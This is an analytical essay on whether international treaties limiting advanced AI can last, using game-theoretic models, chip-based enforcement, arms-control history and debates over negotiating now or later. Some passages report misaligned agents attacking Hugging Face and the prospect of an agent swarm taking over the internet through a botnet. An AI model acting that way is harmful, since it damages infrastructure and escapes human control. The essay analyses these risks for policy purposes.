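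#### Inspectors already on site

The START I treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union shows that rivals can accept extensive inspections. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) describes routine inspections, short-notice inspections of suspect activities, and a permanent presence at certain facilities, where inspectors could check every vehicle and container large enough to hold a banned item. An AI treaty could put inspectors in data centres while fear was still strong. Finke suggests that states in the 1960s accepted nuclear inspections because they believed so strongly in the danger of nuclear war, and that the inspections might otherwise have seemed expensive or intrusive.

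Once inspectors are in place, a government that wants to hide something has to deceive or expel them. Expelling them warns other governments, but the warning helps only if those governments use the time it gives them. North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month, and tested a bomb in 2006. Other countries had almost four years' warning and still failed to prevent the test.

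The economist Li Gan's model in *Agreements Have a Clock* helps show how alignment would affect whether an agreement lasts. Two countries pause AI development, and each pays for monitoring that may reveal a secret advance by the other. In Gan's illustrative payoffs, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, successful cheating 3.2 and an open race 1.0. Because a race is so much worse than cooperation, a 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating.

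That result depends heavily on the danger of racing. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, of which 0.9 comes from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from money saved on development. If alignment reduced every risk of catastrophe in the model to almost zero, the same formulas would make cooperation worth 2.8, successful cheating 4.2 and a race 2.2. The required chance of detection would rise to 70 per cent. Each country would gain only 0.6 from cooperating, so it would be willing to spend less on monitoring even though it needed more. Even with a full year to respond to cheating, monitoring would have to cost less than a quarter of what Gan assumes for the two to keep cooperating.

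The agreement weakens over time even if alignment remains unsolved. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that starts cheating later can catch up faster. At the start, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader paused, but after two years it would need fewer than six. With Gan's original payoffs, the two countries can sustain cooperation only until about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about month 32, while matched safety research that both sides can verify extends it to about month 25. Research that makes the pause safer therefore helps sustain it, but research that makes racing equally safe would weaken it.

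Inspection would probably also become more intrusive. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology is not deeply integrated into the military and economy. Before superintelligence exists, a project to build it meets both conditions fairly well. Once obedient superintelligence runs factories and military logistics, inspectors would have to inspect almost everything. Having them in place early is useful, but states would later have to accept a much wider mandate.

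#### Limits built into chips

Chips could enforce some rules without relying on a government's continuing goodwill. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines a device, called a flexHEG, that would sit alongside an AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The device could report what the chip had been computing in a form that other countries could check, or block forbidden computations.

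An agreement could be verification-based or ruleset-based. In a verification-based agreement, chips only report how they are used, and states respond to a breach by retaliating or leaving. In a ruleset-based agreement, chips block any use that breaks the rules, and the rules can be changed only with cryptographic signatures from all or most of the members. A government couldn't leave suddenly, because it couldn't rewrite the rules on its own chips. It could manufacture chips without the enforcement mechanism, but this would take time and give others a chance to react.

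Their model asks whether either side gains by defecting first. Cooperation is worth 1 to each side, and both losing the race and a shared catastrophe are worth 0. If U is the value of winning, P the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and W the chance that the first defector wins, an agreement is stable when

U × (1 − P) × W < 1.

If U is 1.5 and P is 10 per cent, an agreement is stable when the first defector's chance of winning is below 74 per cent. Aarne and Petrie think a good verification system could detect cheating quickly enough to keep the chance below this threshold.

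In this model, the agreement's stability depends more on how much a government wants to win than on whether its AI obeys. Alignment lowers P, but perhaps by less than the timing argument suggests, because P also includes war and catastrophic misuse. Even if P fell to zero, the agreement would stay stable with U at 1.5 as long as the first defector's chance of winning was below 67 per cent. With U at 2, that limit would fall from 56 to 50 per cent, and any advantage from moving first would break the agreement.

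The limit in the worked example is less hopeful, at 53 per cent, mainly because the example values a rival's victory at 0.2 instead of 0. If the example also treated losing as being as bad as extinction, the limit would be 63 per cent. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather lose to other people than be killed by AI, which makes defection more tempting than their model implies.

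They prefer the kind of agreement that gives the first defector the smaller advantage, which they think is usually verification. Under verification, both states' chips still work without restriction, so a state that discovers its rival cheating can resume the race at once, and the first defector's chance of winning stays close to a half. Under a ruleset, a state might secretly discover a flaw that unlocks its own chips while its rival's stay locked. It might even refuse to sign the update that would unlock its rival's chips.

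If a short burst of forbidden computing could be decisive, a rival's quick response would come too late, and chips that prevented the burst would be safer than relying on verification. Aarne and Petrie don't currently find this very plausible, because with nearly continuous verification the burst might have to succeed within hours. They also warn that a verification-based agreement could collapse very quickly, since both sides would still have large amounts of unrestricted computing power that they could turn to dangerous work.

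Their preference for verification suits the case where one side cheats. It fits less well if both sides lose interest after alignment is solved, because an agreement that everyone can leave quickly does little to keep them in it. A ruleset would at least make them negotiate before ending it. But chips would do little to enforce limits on use because, as Aarne and Petrie point out, whether a use is malicious often depends on what people do with the result.

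#### Benefits that stop on breach

A treaty could give each member something valuable every year, such as access to the other's markets, medicines designed by AI, or a share of the income from large data centres. A member caught cheating would lose these benefits. In the table above, they can raise both the value of the shared order and the penalty.

The threat of losing a treaty's benefits may not deter a state that expects to cheat and win the race to superintelligence, because an obedient superintelligence could soon let it replace what it lost by designing its own medicines and building its own industries. The threat works only if the state expects the race to be long or thinks it might well lose. The benefits also have to grow as AI becomes more capable, because a yearly payment that seemed generous at signing could look trivial ten years later beside the gains from breaking the treaty.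 The state that cuts off the benefits usually gives up something too, and if its own companies depend on the trade, it may be slow to act on ambiguous evidence.

#### Domestic law and constituencies

Governments can also make leaving difficult for themselves. A legislature could turn the treaty's limits into criminal law, so that a president would need its consent to lift them. Over time, others would come to depend on the treaty too. Auditors and the makers of monitored chips would lose business if it ended, and allied governments that had planned their defences around it would protest. The Montreal Protocol similarly benefited because some chemical companies could profit by selling substitutes for the substances it phased out.

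An American president may be able to withdraw from an AI treaty without Congress. When President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 32 members of Congress sued him on the ground that he needed Congress's approval. A federal judge dismissed the case at the end of 2002, six months after the withdrawal took effect. Domestic law would therefore have to restrict AI directly rather than rely on the treaty's legal status.

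China's leaders face fewer independent courts and legislators than American leaders do, so a law that bound the United States might do little to reassure Washington about Beijing. AI companies and armed forces that wanted the limits to end would be among the most powerful groups in both countries. People who depended on the treaty would therefore need to be well organised by the time progress on alignment made it inconvenient.

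#### A lead too small to exploit

Cheating gains a state little if it can't build a useful lead before its rival catches up. Negotiators could therefore try to keep the two countries' AI capabilities close, or make it slow for either to restart development. *AI 2040* relies on both, through openness about research and through data centres that each side can destroy.

*Agreements Have a Clock* shows why equality doesn't guarantee stability. A follower six months behind the leader, but with as much computing power, could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the two countries were equal in both capability and computing power, either would move ahead as soon as it cheated. Whether the agreement lasts then depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. In Gan's example, cooperation between equals never works if a six-month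 lead is decisive. The agreement can last until about month 12 if a decisive lead is 12 months, and until about month 23 if it is 18 months.

Physical limits on rebuilding could give an agreement more time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let existing chips keep running, and acknowledges that this might let a country break out quickly. If countries dismantled those chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. That would deter cheating whatever governments had come to believe about alignment. But it would also deprive everyone of safe uses of AI, so the draft takes the more permissive option and depends on verification and the will to enforce it being enough.

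A leading state could instead keep its advantage and promise to leave its rivals alone. Aarne and Petrie call this a sovereignty guarantee, and contrast it with a balance-of-power guarantee, under which states share technology or hold it back so that none gets far ahead. The leader would much prefer a sovereignty guarantee, since it could keep most of the benefits of its AI. But new technologies might later threaten its rivals in unforeseen ways, and by then they would have little left to bargain with. They therefore have reason to demand a balance of power while they still have leverage, for the same reason that the weaker state in Fearon's model acts early.

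A joint agreement may make it easier to keep states' AI capabilities from getting too far apart. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that several countries acting together might have stronger ways to restrain themselves than one acting alone. It leaves open whether deliberately preserving a balance of capabilities would better reduce the risk of preventive war.

### What happened to earlier limits

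Arms control is a rough test of whether limits last when interests change. Some treaties covered things that nobody could use yet or that nobody badly wanted, while others covered weapons that states already had.

| Agreement | What members gave up | Its value to them at the time | Checks | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Military activity and new territorial claims in Antarctica | Low | Any full member can inspect any station | Still in force, and stricter since 1991 |
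| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Nuclear weapons in orbit and national claims to the Moon | Low | None for objects in orbit | Still in force, under strain |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | Low for the US, high for the Soviet Union | No routine inspections | Still in force, but the Soviet Union secretly broke it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Nationwide missile defences | Doubtful, since they might not work | Each side's own satellites | The US left in 2002 |
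| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | A whole class of land-based missiles | Moderate | On-site inspections until 2001 | The US left in 2019 |

#### Antarctica and outer space

The Antarctic Treaty is the most encouraging case. Seven countries claimed parts of the continent, and some of the claims overlapped, but none of the countries had much use for the territory. The treaty froze the dispute without asking anyone to give up a claim. When interest in minerals grew, governments negotiated a convention in 1988 that would have allowed mining under certain conditions. Australia and France then refused to ratify it, and in 1991 the members banned mining altogether. By then the treaty had led to regular meetings and scientific programmes, and some governments had come to value the arrangement for its own sake.

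This is some evidence that an early agreement can shape what states later want. But nobody had found minerals in Antarctica that a company could profitably extract, and a country could buy the same minerals elsewhere, so the members gave up little by being strict.

The Outer Space Treaty has faced a slightly harder test. In 1967, nuclear weapons in orbit looked more expensive and less accurate than missiles on the ground, so the two superpowers gave up little by banning them. The Soviet Union soon developed a system that could send a warhead into space and bring it down before it completed an orbit, but the American government chose not to call this a violation. In 2024, American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites from orbit. Russia denied planning to deploy one, but vetoed a Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the ban. If the reports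 are right, the ban is coming under pressure now that a country sees a good use for the weapons it forbids.

#### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed. His advisers thought that nuclear weapons already deterred attack, that biological weapons were unreliable on the battlefield, and that poorer countries could copy them cheaply. The United States had already decided to give up these weapons when it joined the convention.

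The Soviet Union signed too, but expanded its biological weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian enterprise. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and it was only in 1992 that President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility.

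The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so the Soviet Union could violate it for nearly two decades with few consequences. The Soviet Union also had no good way to check that the Americans had stopped, and some Soviet officials seem to have assumed that they had not. A treaty on obedient AI that relied on declarations would have both weaknesses, since AI is easier to copy than anthrax and an accident on a closed computer system would leave fewer victims to reveal it. The main reason to hurry would be to secure inspections that could last after the fear fades, because signatures alone did not restrain the Soviet programme.

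#### Missile defence and medium-range missiles

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty rested on a shared American and Soviet worry that missile defences would push both sides to build more missiles. That worry faded when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, while the United States grew more afraid of attacks by small states such as North Korea. Either side could leave the treaty with six months' notice, and the United States gave notice in December 2001. Russia responded by abandoning START II, a treaty to cut nuclear weapons. The United States lost little as a result, since, as *Governing dual-use technologies* notes, disagreements had already kept START II from entering into force.

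The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had much stronger verification. The two sides destroyed almost 2,700 missiles, and inspectors could visit for 13 years. Both governments later became unhappy that other countries, especially China, could build missiles the treaty denied them. The United States also accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied. The alleged tests came after the inspections had ended. This suggests that an AI treaty shouldn't let its inspections lapse once everyone seems satisfied, although continued inspections might not have prevented the alleged tests.

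Both treaties nevertheless outlived the situation that produced them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted ten years after the Soviet collapse, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty almost 28. To leave, a government had to take the initiative, annoy its allies and defend the decision at home, and for years no president thought the gain was worth it. An AI treaty might benefit from the same inertia if obedient AI offered only modest advantages at first.

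#### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan to control the atomic bomb. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, and no country could veto punishment for violations. Once the controls were working, the United States would give up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs before the controls were set up. The commission that considered the plan approved it in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

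Each side's proposed sequence of steps left the other exposed. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own project while the United States still had bombs and could find a reason to delay giving them up. Under the Soviet sequence, the United States would have disarmed before it could check anything. Even if both had disarmed, American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb. Distrust between Washington and Moscow made this worse, but better intentions would not have removed the commitment problem.

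The failure of the Baruch Plan gives some support to the timing argument. Negotiations began after one state had the atomic bomb, and that state would have had to give up an advantage its rival was determined to match. Whoever discovered reliable alignment would be in a similar position. But an earlier start might not have saved the plan. In 1939 few governments believed that a bomb was possible, and by the time they did, they were at war.

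#### How well the cases fit

These cases are few, and each has several plausible explanations. The bigger problem is that states choose which treaties to sign. They may have accepted limits on Antarctica and orbiting weapons because they didn't want those things, and the limits may have lasted because they still don't. In that case, signing early did not cause the restraint, and a treaty limiting something both sides badly wanted would fare much worse. The Soviet biological programme fits this explanation, since the one state known to have wanted the banned weapons on a large scale built them anyway.

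Antarctic mining is the best evidence that an agreement can survive growing interest in what it restricts, because members tightened the rules as interest rose. But the United States and China already value advanced AI far more than anyone valued Antarctic minerals in 1991. Even a treaty made before anyone had built superintelligence would have to restrict something that governments already wanted.

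None of these treaties began with a fear of accidents that faded once engineers had solved the problem. The missile treaties show that agreements can survive for years after the original motive weakens, but the states that left them gained slowly. The United States placed its first long-range interceptors in Alaska two years after leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and they did not threaten Russia's ability to retaliate. A government that expected obedient superintelligence to give it a decisive advantage within months would have far less reason to put up with an inconvenient treaty for another decade.

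## The case for negotiating later

Governments may see little reason to hurry to sign an AI treaty that might collapse as soon as alignment succeeds. Some writers think they should wait. A common version of this view is that the United States should first get far enough ahead of China to set the terms.

### Getting ahead first

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the United States to build a healthy lead over China, part of which it could give up if safety needed more time. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer its rivals a deal. In the passage Carlsmith quotes, the United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and they would accept non-proliferation and safety norms. Aschenbrenner expected China to agree because it would know it couldn't win.

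Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, described a similar plan the same year and called it an "entente". A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI chips, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority (the stick) and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it (the carrot). Amodei wasn't writing mainly about safety, but Carlsmith notes that the same coalition could enforce limits on dangerous AI.

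A coalition strong enough to impose limits on its rivals could also license its own projects without showing those rivals anything, which equals would struggle to do. Carlsmith wants developers to be able to go ahead once they have shown that their next system is safe. Inside one country, a regulator can handle this. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and manufacturers can keep their designs from competitors. Under an agreement between equals, an American company would have to show its most valuable secrets to an international body. If some of that body's staff came from China, Washington would assume that Beijing would soon have the secrets too and could use them in a hidden project.

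The earlier worked example shows roughly how likely a better deal would have to be to justify trying to get ahead first. In that example, mutual restraint between equals is worth 0.54 to each country and a mutual race 0.29. Suppose that a deal on American terms would give the United States an order worth 0.8 instead of 0.6, or 0.72 after allowing for a 10 per cent risk of extinction. If trying to get ahead leads either to that deal or to a mutual race, the United States should turn down a certain deal today only if its chance of the better one is above 58 per cent. But no certain deal is on offer today. If talks now had a 20 per cent chance of success, and failure meant a race, a 12 per cent chance of the better deal would be enough. Much of the case for getting ahead therefore depends on pessimism about diplomacy now.

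#### What the rival does in the meantime

Aschenbrenner worried about "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage Western projects, and hoped that his offer would prevent them. But he would have the United States make the offer only once it was clearly winning. Beijing would probably see defeat coming before then, while it could still strike or speed up its own AI work. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Aschenbrenner seems to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and could then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its terms or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses.

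Good intentions might do little to reassure a rival. War on the Rocks' *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* recounts a crisis simulation from the 2010s in which the American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines to reassure Beijing. The Chinese team thought the carrier was now ideally placed to launch an attack, and less vulnerable to one. A coalition openly seeking military superiority would find it even harder to reassure others.

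Nuclear arms control may be a parallel. China has continued to reject engagement on it while rapidly expanding its nuclear forces, as Albertson (2026) notes in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*. A state that would rather catch up than negotiate from a weaker position would be expected to do this, though Beijing may have other reasons. Even if China did agree to negotiate, the commitment problem would make a promise of non-interference hard to trust.

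#### What the leader wants by then

The leading country might also lose interest in limits. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would want a safety regime, whereas the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. A president who planned to use the lead to improve safety could be out of office before the country had one. Rendall and colleagues add that although Aschenbrenner feared lasting totalitarian rule, an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home.

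In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the whole strategy fundamentally flawed and against American interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. He thinks AGI will probably arrive before anyone can control it, in which case the winner of the race would have nothing to bargain with. In the discussion that followed, he argued that even someone who considered permanent dictatorship much more likely than extinction would be crazy to build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it. He thinks both countries would do better to build powerful AI tools they could control and keep deterring each other as they do now.

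The disagreement may come from different estimates of how likely people are to keep control of AI. Suppose both sides think that, if people do keep control, there is a 60 per cent chance that some government uses AI to rule for ever. Someone who is 90 per cent confident of control then puts the overall risk of dictatorship at 54 per cent and the risk of losing control at 10 per cent, and will want the right country to win. Someone who is only 20 per cent confident puts those risks at 12 and 80 per cent, and will want everyone to stop.

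In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy, alliances and everything else that makes a country strong. This is a serious problem for any strategy of dominance, but only while control is in doubt. If engineers learned to control AGI in time, the entente would look much more attractive to its members, and they would have less reason to offer China anything.

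### What Amodei's 2026 essay changes

By September 2026, Amodei wanted the coalition to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gives two reasons: AI has started to speed up AI development, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July showed what a misaligned swarm could do. He worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

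His plan has three steps, which he says need not come strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic has committed itself to this.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
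3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can and with proper attention to verification.

Companies would keep training models, but would take enough time to make each one safe. This is a big change from a plan that relied on scaling quickly, but Amodei's view of China has changed much less. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he still insists that any slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He also backs chip controls, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of someone else's model without permission).

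The lead now matters mostly because it gives a country time to slow down. Carlsmith calls using it this way "burning a lead", and the weakness is that a country can slow down only by as much as it is ahead. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei accepts this constraint. Amodei also thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. If the American lead is shorter than that, the democracies would have to start racing again before the work was done, or get China's agreement after all. So the essay's approach may mean negotiating with China sooner, even though the essay lists that negotiation last.

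Amodei's essay may not have made the negotiation easier. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci objects that Amodei wants to negotiate with China while calling it authoritarian and a grave danger. Falcucci says Amodei's arguments for export controls may be sound, but putting them first gives up political room for manoeuvre in return for material leverage. Falcucci would start with what both countries stand to lose. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto quotes the hostile response from China's Global Times, which accused the United States of trying to preserve its "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology.

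### Rules for systems nobody has seen

Anyone who writes a rule for future AI has to guess which systems will be dangerous. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a slowdown made little sense, because researchers could not have used the time well. The models of that year couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone very effectively, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models.

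His point about research also applies to treaties. Negotiators in 2023 might have written careful rules about what a chatbot may say but none about a thousand agents working together. Carlsmith also warns against treating AI capability as a single scale with superintelligence at the top. Narrow systems, or systems that pursue only short-term goals, might bring many of the same benefits with less risk, and a crude limit on capability could ban them along with dangerous systems.

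As algorithms improve, a treaty also has to keep lowering its limit on computing power, and nobody knows how quickly. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. To hold capability steady, a treaty would have to cut its limit to a tenth of its original level in about 27 months at the central estimate, or in 17 or 47 months at the ends of the range. A schedule fixed when the treaty is signed could easily end up too lax to prevent danger, or so strict that it banned harmless work.

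#### Agreements that can change

The usual reply is that governments can start small and revise the rules as they learn. Carlsmith wants restraint to work like a responsible scaling policy, a company's rules for adding safeguards as its models become more capable. Regulators would apply a standard at each new level of AI capability and adjust it as they learned more, rather than assume that one long pause had solved the problem permanently.

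The *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, by Bill of the newsletter Sinocism, has a similar structure for diplomacy. American and Chinese officials would meet every quarter in a neutral country, with working groups in between. They would begin with dangers that neither country can handle alone, such as accidents involving nuclear command systems and the creation of mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. Agreements that worked could later extend to other countries. Starting with shared dangers requires little trust, but it leaves the hardest limits until last, when one side may no longer want them.

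Every revision also means renegotiating the agreement, and the result depends on which side is stronger by then. If the old rules stay in force until both sides approve new ones, a state that benefits from a gap in the rules can keep it open by refusing to negotiate. But a state that wants to be free of the rules can do the same if they lapse without a new agreement.

The Montreal Protocol avoids this problem. Its members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on substances it already covers, and the result binds even those who voted against it. Adding a new substance requires an amendment that each country must ratify. But a vote can't settle a dispute between two countries, since either can block the other. Washington and Beijing would have to give a body that neither controlled some of the power to revise the rules, or agree in advance on tests that would trigger stricter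 limits. Agreeing early on how to revise the rules may therefore matter more than agreeing early on the rules themselves.

### Waiting for a warning

Another argument is that governments won't accept serious limits until something frightens them, so talks will go better after a bad accident or the first sight of a superhuman machine. Frightened governments can do things that would have seemed absurd a few years earlier. Carlsmith thinks political will is the main obstacle to restraint, and that people judge its prospects too much by today's politics. He cites Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who point out that the Allies in the Second World War mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money.

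The Hugging Face attack was a small test of this idea. As Alberto reports, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposal, and Altman said OpenAI would let in independent evaluators as well. Trump rejected a slowdown. The attack may have influenced the companies, but it did not lead either government to limit development. Amodei admits that people can easily dismiss the attack because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, so a worse accident might still persuade them.

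A warning is useful only if it alarms presidents while leaving them able to act. If Amodei is right that agents could go from breaking into one company to taking over the internet in about a year, there might not be many accidents in between. Governments are also slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. It says that AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in four years. If diplomats need several years to negotiate after a warning, the warning has to come at least that long before the danger.

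The first superhuman system might not frighten leaders into signing a treaty. If it did as it was told, they could easily see it as a prize, and their fear would already be fading. If nobody could control it, there might be no time left to negotiate.

Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 20 per cent chance of a useful warning, a 10 per cent chance that alignment becomes reliable, and a 5 per cent chance of an irreversible loss of control. The chance that the warning comes first is then 20/35, or about 57 per cent. If governments had an even chance of reaching a deal in that case and no chance otherwise, the overall chance of a deal would be about 29 per cent. Waiting would then be better than negotiating now if the chance of a deal today were 20 per cent. But if the yearly chance of reliable alignment were above 25 per cent, waiting would be worse.

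Governments can use the time before a warning to prepare. Carlsmith favours "building the brakes", which means making restraint possible in case stronger evidence shows it is needed. Governments could track chips, train inspectors and draft treaty text without first agreeing that AI is too dangerous to build. This would also shorten the delay between the warning and the deal.

### What restraint costs

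Carlsmith supports serious work on restraint, but he thinks its advocates should admit that it could do harm. His biggest concern is concentrated power. Governments would need a degree of surveillance he finds extremely scary to be confident that nobody anywhere was secretly working on better algorithms. He also worries about plans in which one country or coalition, even a democratic one, enforces the limits through military dominance. He suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies and giving their powers an expiry date. Unrestrained development could concentrate power too, and a slowdown might give countries time to strengthen their checks and balances.

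Democracies might also lose ground to authoritarian states under an agreement. An agreement could in principle freeze everyone where they are, but Carlsmith expects that in practice the leader could lose some or all of its lead, because a pause gives others time to catch up and licensing may expose its secrets. He thinks people in AI safety have been too unwilling to acknowledge this trade-off. The trade-off gives a leader some reason to wait until it could lose some ground without serious harm, though its lead may shrink while it waits.

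The third problem is that restraint may not last. If the leader paused and algorithms kept improving at the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, a rogue project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress might slow during a pause, or speed up if AI did the research. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could hold back dangerous systems for at least a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades.

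Perhaps the best reason not to start a halt too soon is that governments may be able to sustain one for only a few years. If so, they should save it for when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones. But governments can still sign the treaty early and let a capability threshold trigger the halt, as MacAskill's plan does for its one-month pause.

#### The people who die waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a harm from delay that most proposals ignore. If safe superintelligence could greatly extend human life, some people alive today will die because it came too late. Carlsmith summarises Bostrom's 2026 analysis as finding that people now living would benefit from a delay of a few years at most, but not from one of a decade or more. This can hold even if the initial risk of death from superintelligence is 99 per cent, because the result depends on how fast the risk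 falls.

A simple version of the reasoning shows why. Let M be the chance that building superintelligence now would kill everyone, and m the chance of dying from something else during a year's wait. If people care only about living to see safe superintelligence, and it would remove all other dangers, the wait is worthwhile when M falls by more than

m(1 − M)/(1 − m).

The table applies this to three estimates of m. In each case, M starts at 50 per cent and halves every year.

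| Danger during the wait | Yearly risk (m) | Fall in M needed to justify the first year | Best length of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of an individual, Bostrom's estimate | 2.5% | 1.3 points | 4 years |
| Death of an individual, Carlsmith's estimate | 0.75% | 0.4 points | 6 years |
| Existential catastrophe not caused by AI, Carlsmith's estimate | 0.1% | 0.05 points | 8 years |

The first year of waiting is easy to justify on any of these estimates. Later years are harder to justify because there is less risk left to remove. If M started at 99 per cent, a fall of less than 0.03 percentage points would justify the first year even with Bostrom's death rate, since almost everyone would die if nobody waited.

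Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's death rate is too high, and that leaving out future generations is a glaring moral omission. He would accept a delay of at least a few years, and potentially quite a bit longer. But he agrees that delay does harm, and would do more if AI made engineered pandemics more likely in the meantime. He therefore warns against keeping a halt in place until someone produces a formal proof of safety or nearly every expert agrees. The Future of Life Institute's demand for broad scientific consensus could prolong a halt long after it stopped saving lives.

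Bostrom's argument applies to halts and is much weaker against limits on use. A promise not to use AI against a rival's nuclear forces doesn't delay a cancer drug. Negotiating a halt early doesn't shorten anyone's life either, if the halt itself starts later and has a workable way to end.

### When waiting is better

Governments that negotiate now can usually try again later. With the earlier numbers, a government that waits for a warning has a 29 per cent chance of a deal. One that tries today, with a 20 per cent chance of success, and tries again after a warning if it fails, has a 43 per cent chance. Waiting is better only if a failed attempt makes a later deal much less likely, in this example by reducing the chance of a deal after a warning from 50 per cent to below 19 per cent.

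A failed first proposal could do harm if it convinced Beijing that all talk of safety was a trick to hold China back. A successful early treaty could also do harm if it started a halt immediately and was very hard to change, and no other treaty was on offer. Governments would then use up the few years of restraint they could sustain while the most dangerous systems were still far off.

Waiting for a stronger position makes sense only if the side that is ahead has a lead that will last, a rival that can't strike or catch up first, and some assurance that its own future leaders will still want limits. It must also be able to control the AI systems it builds while extending its lead.

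Waiting will probably lose the chance of a deal if alignment could come soon, or if a laboratory could solve it in secret. Negotiators in Washington or Beijing might then still be waiting for a frightening accident when one government already had AI it trusted. Waiting will probably also lose the deal if AI goes from causing minor incidents to irreversible ones faster than governments can draft a treaty. Delay most reduces the chance of agreeing on limits to how AI is used, because a late accident might still persuade governments to halt AI they can't control but would give them little reason to restrict AI that obeys them.
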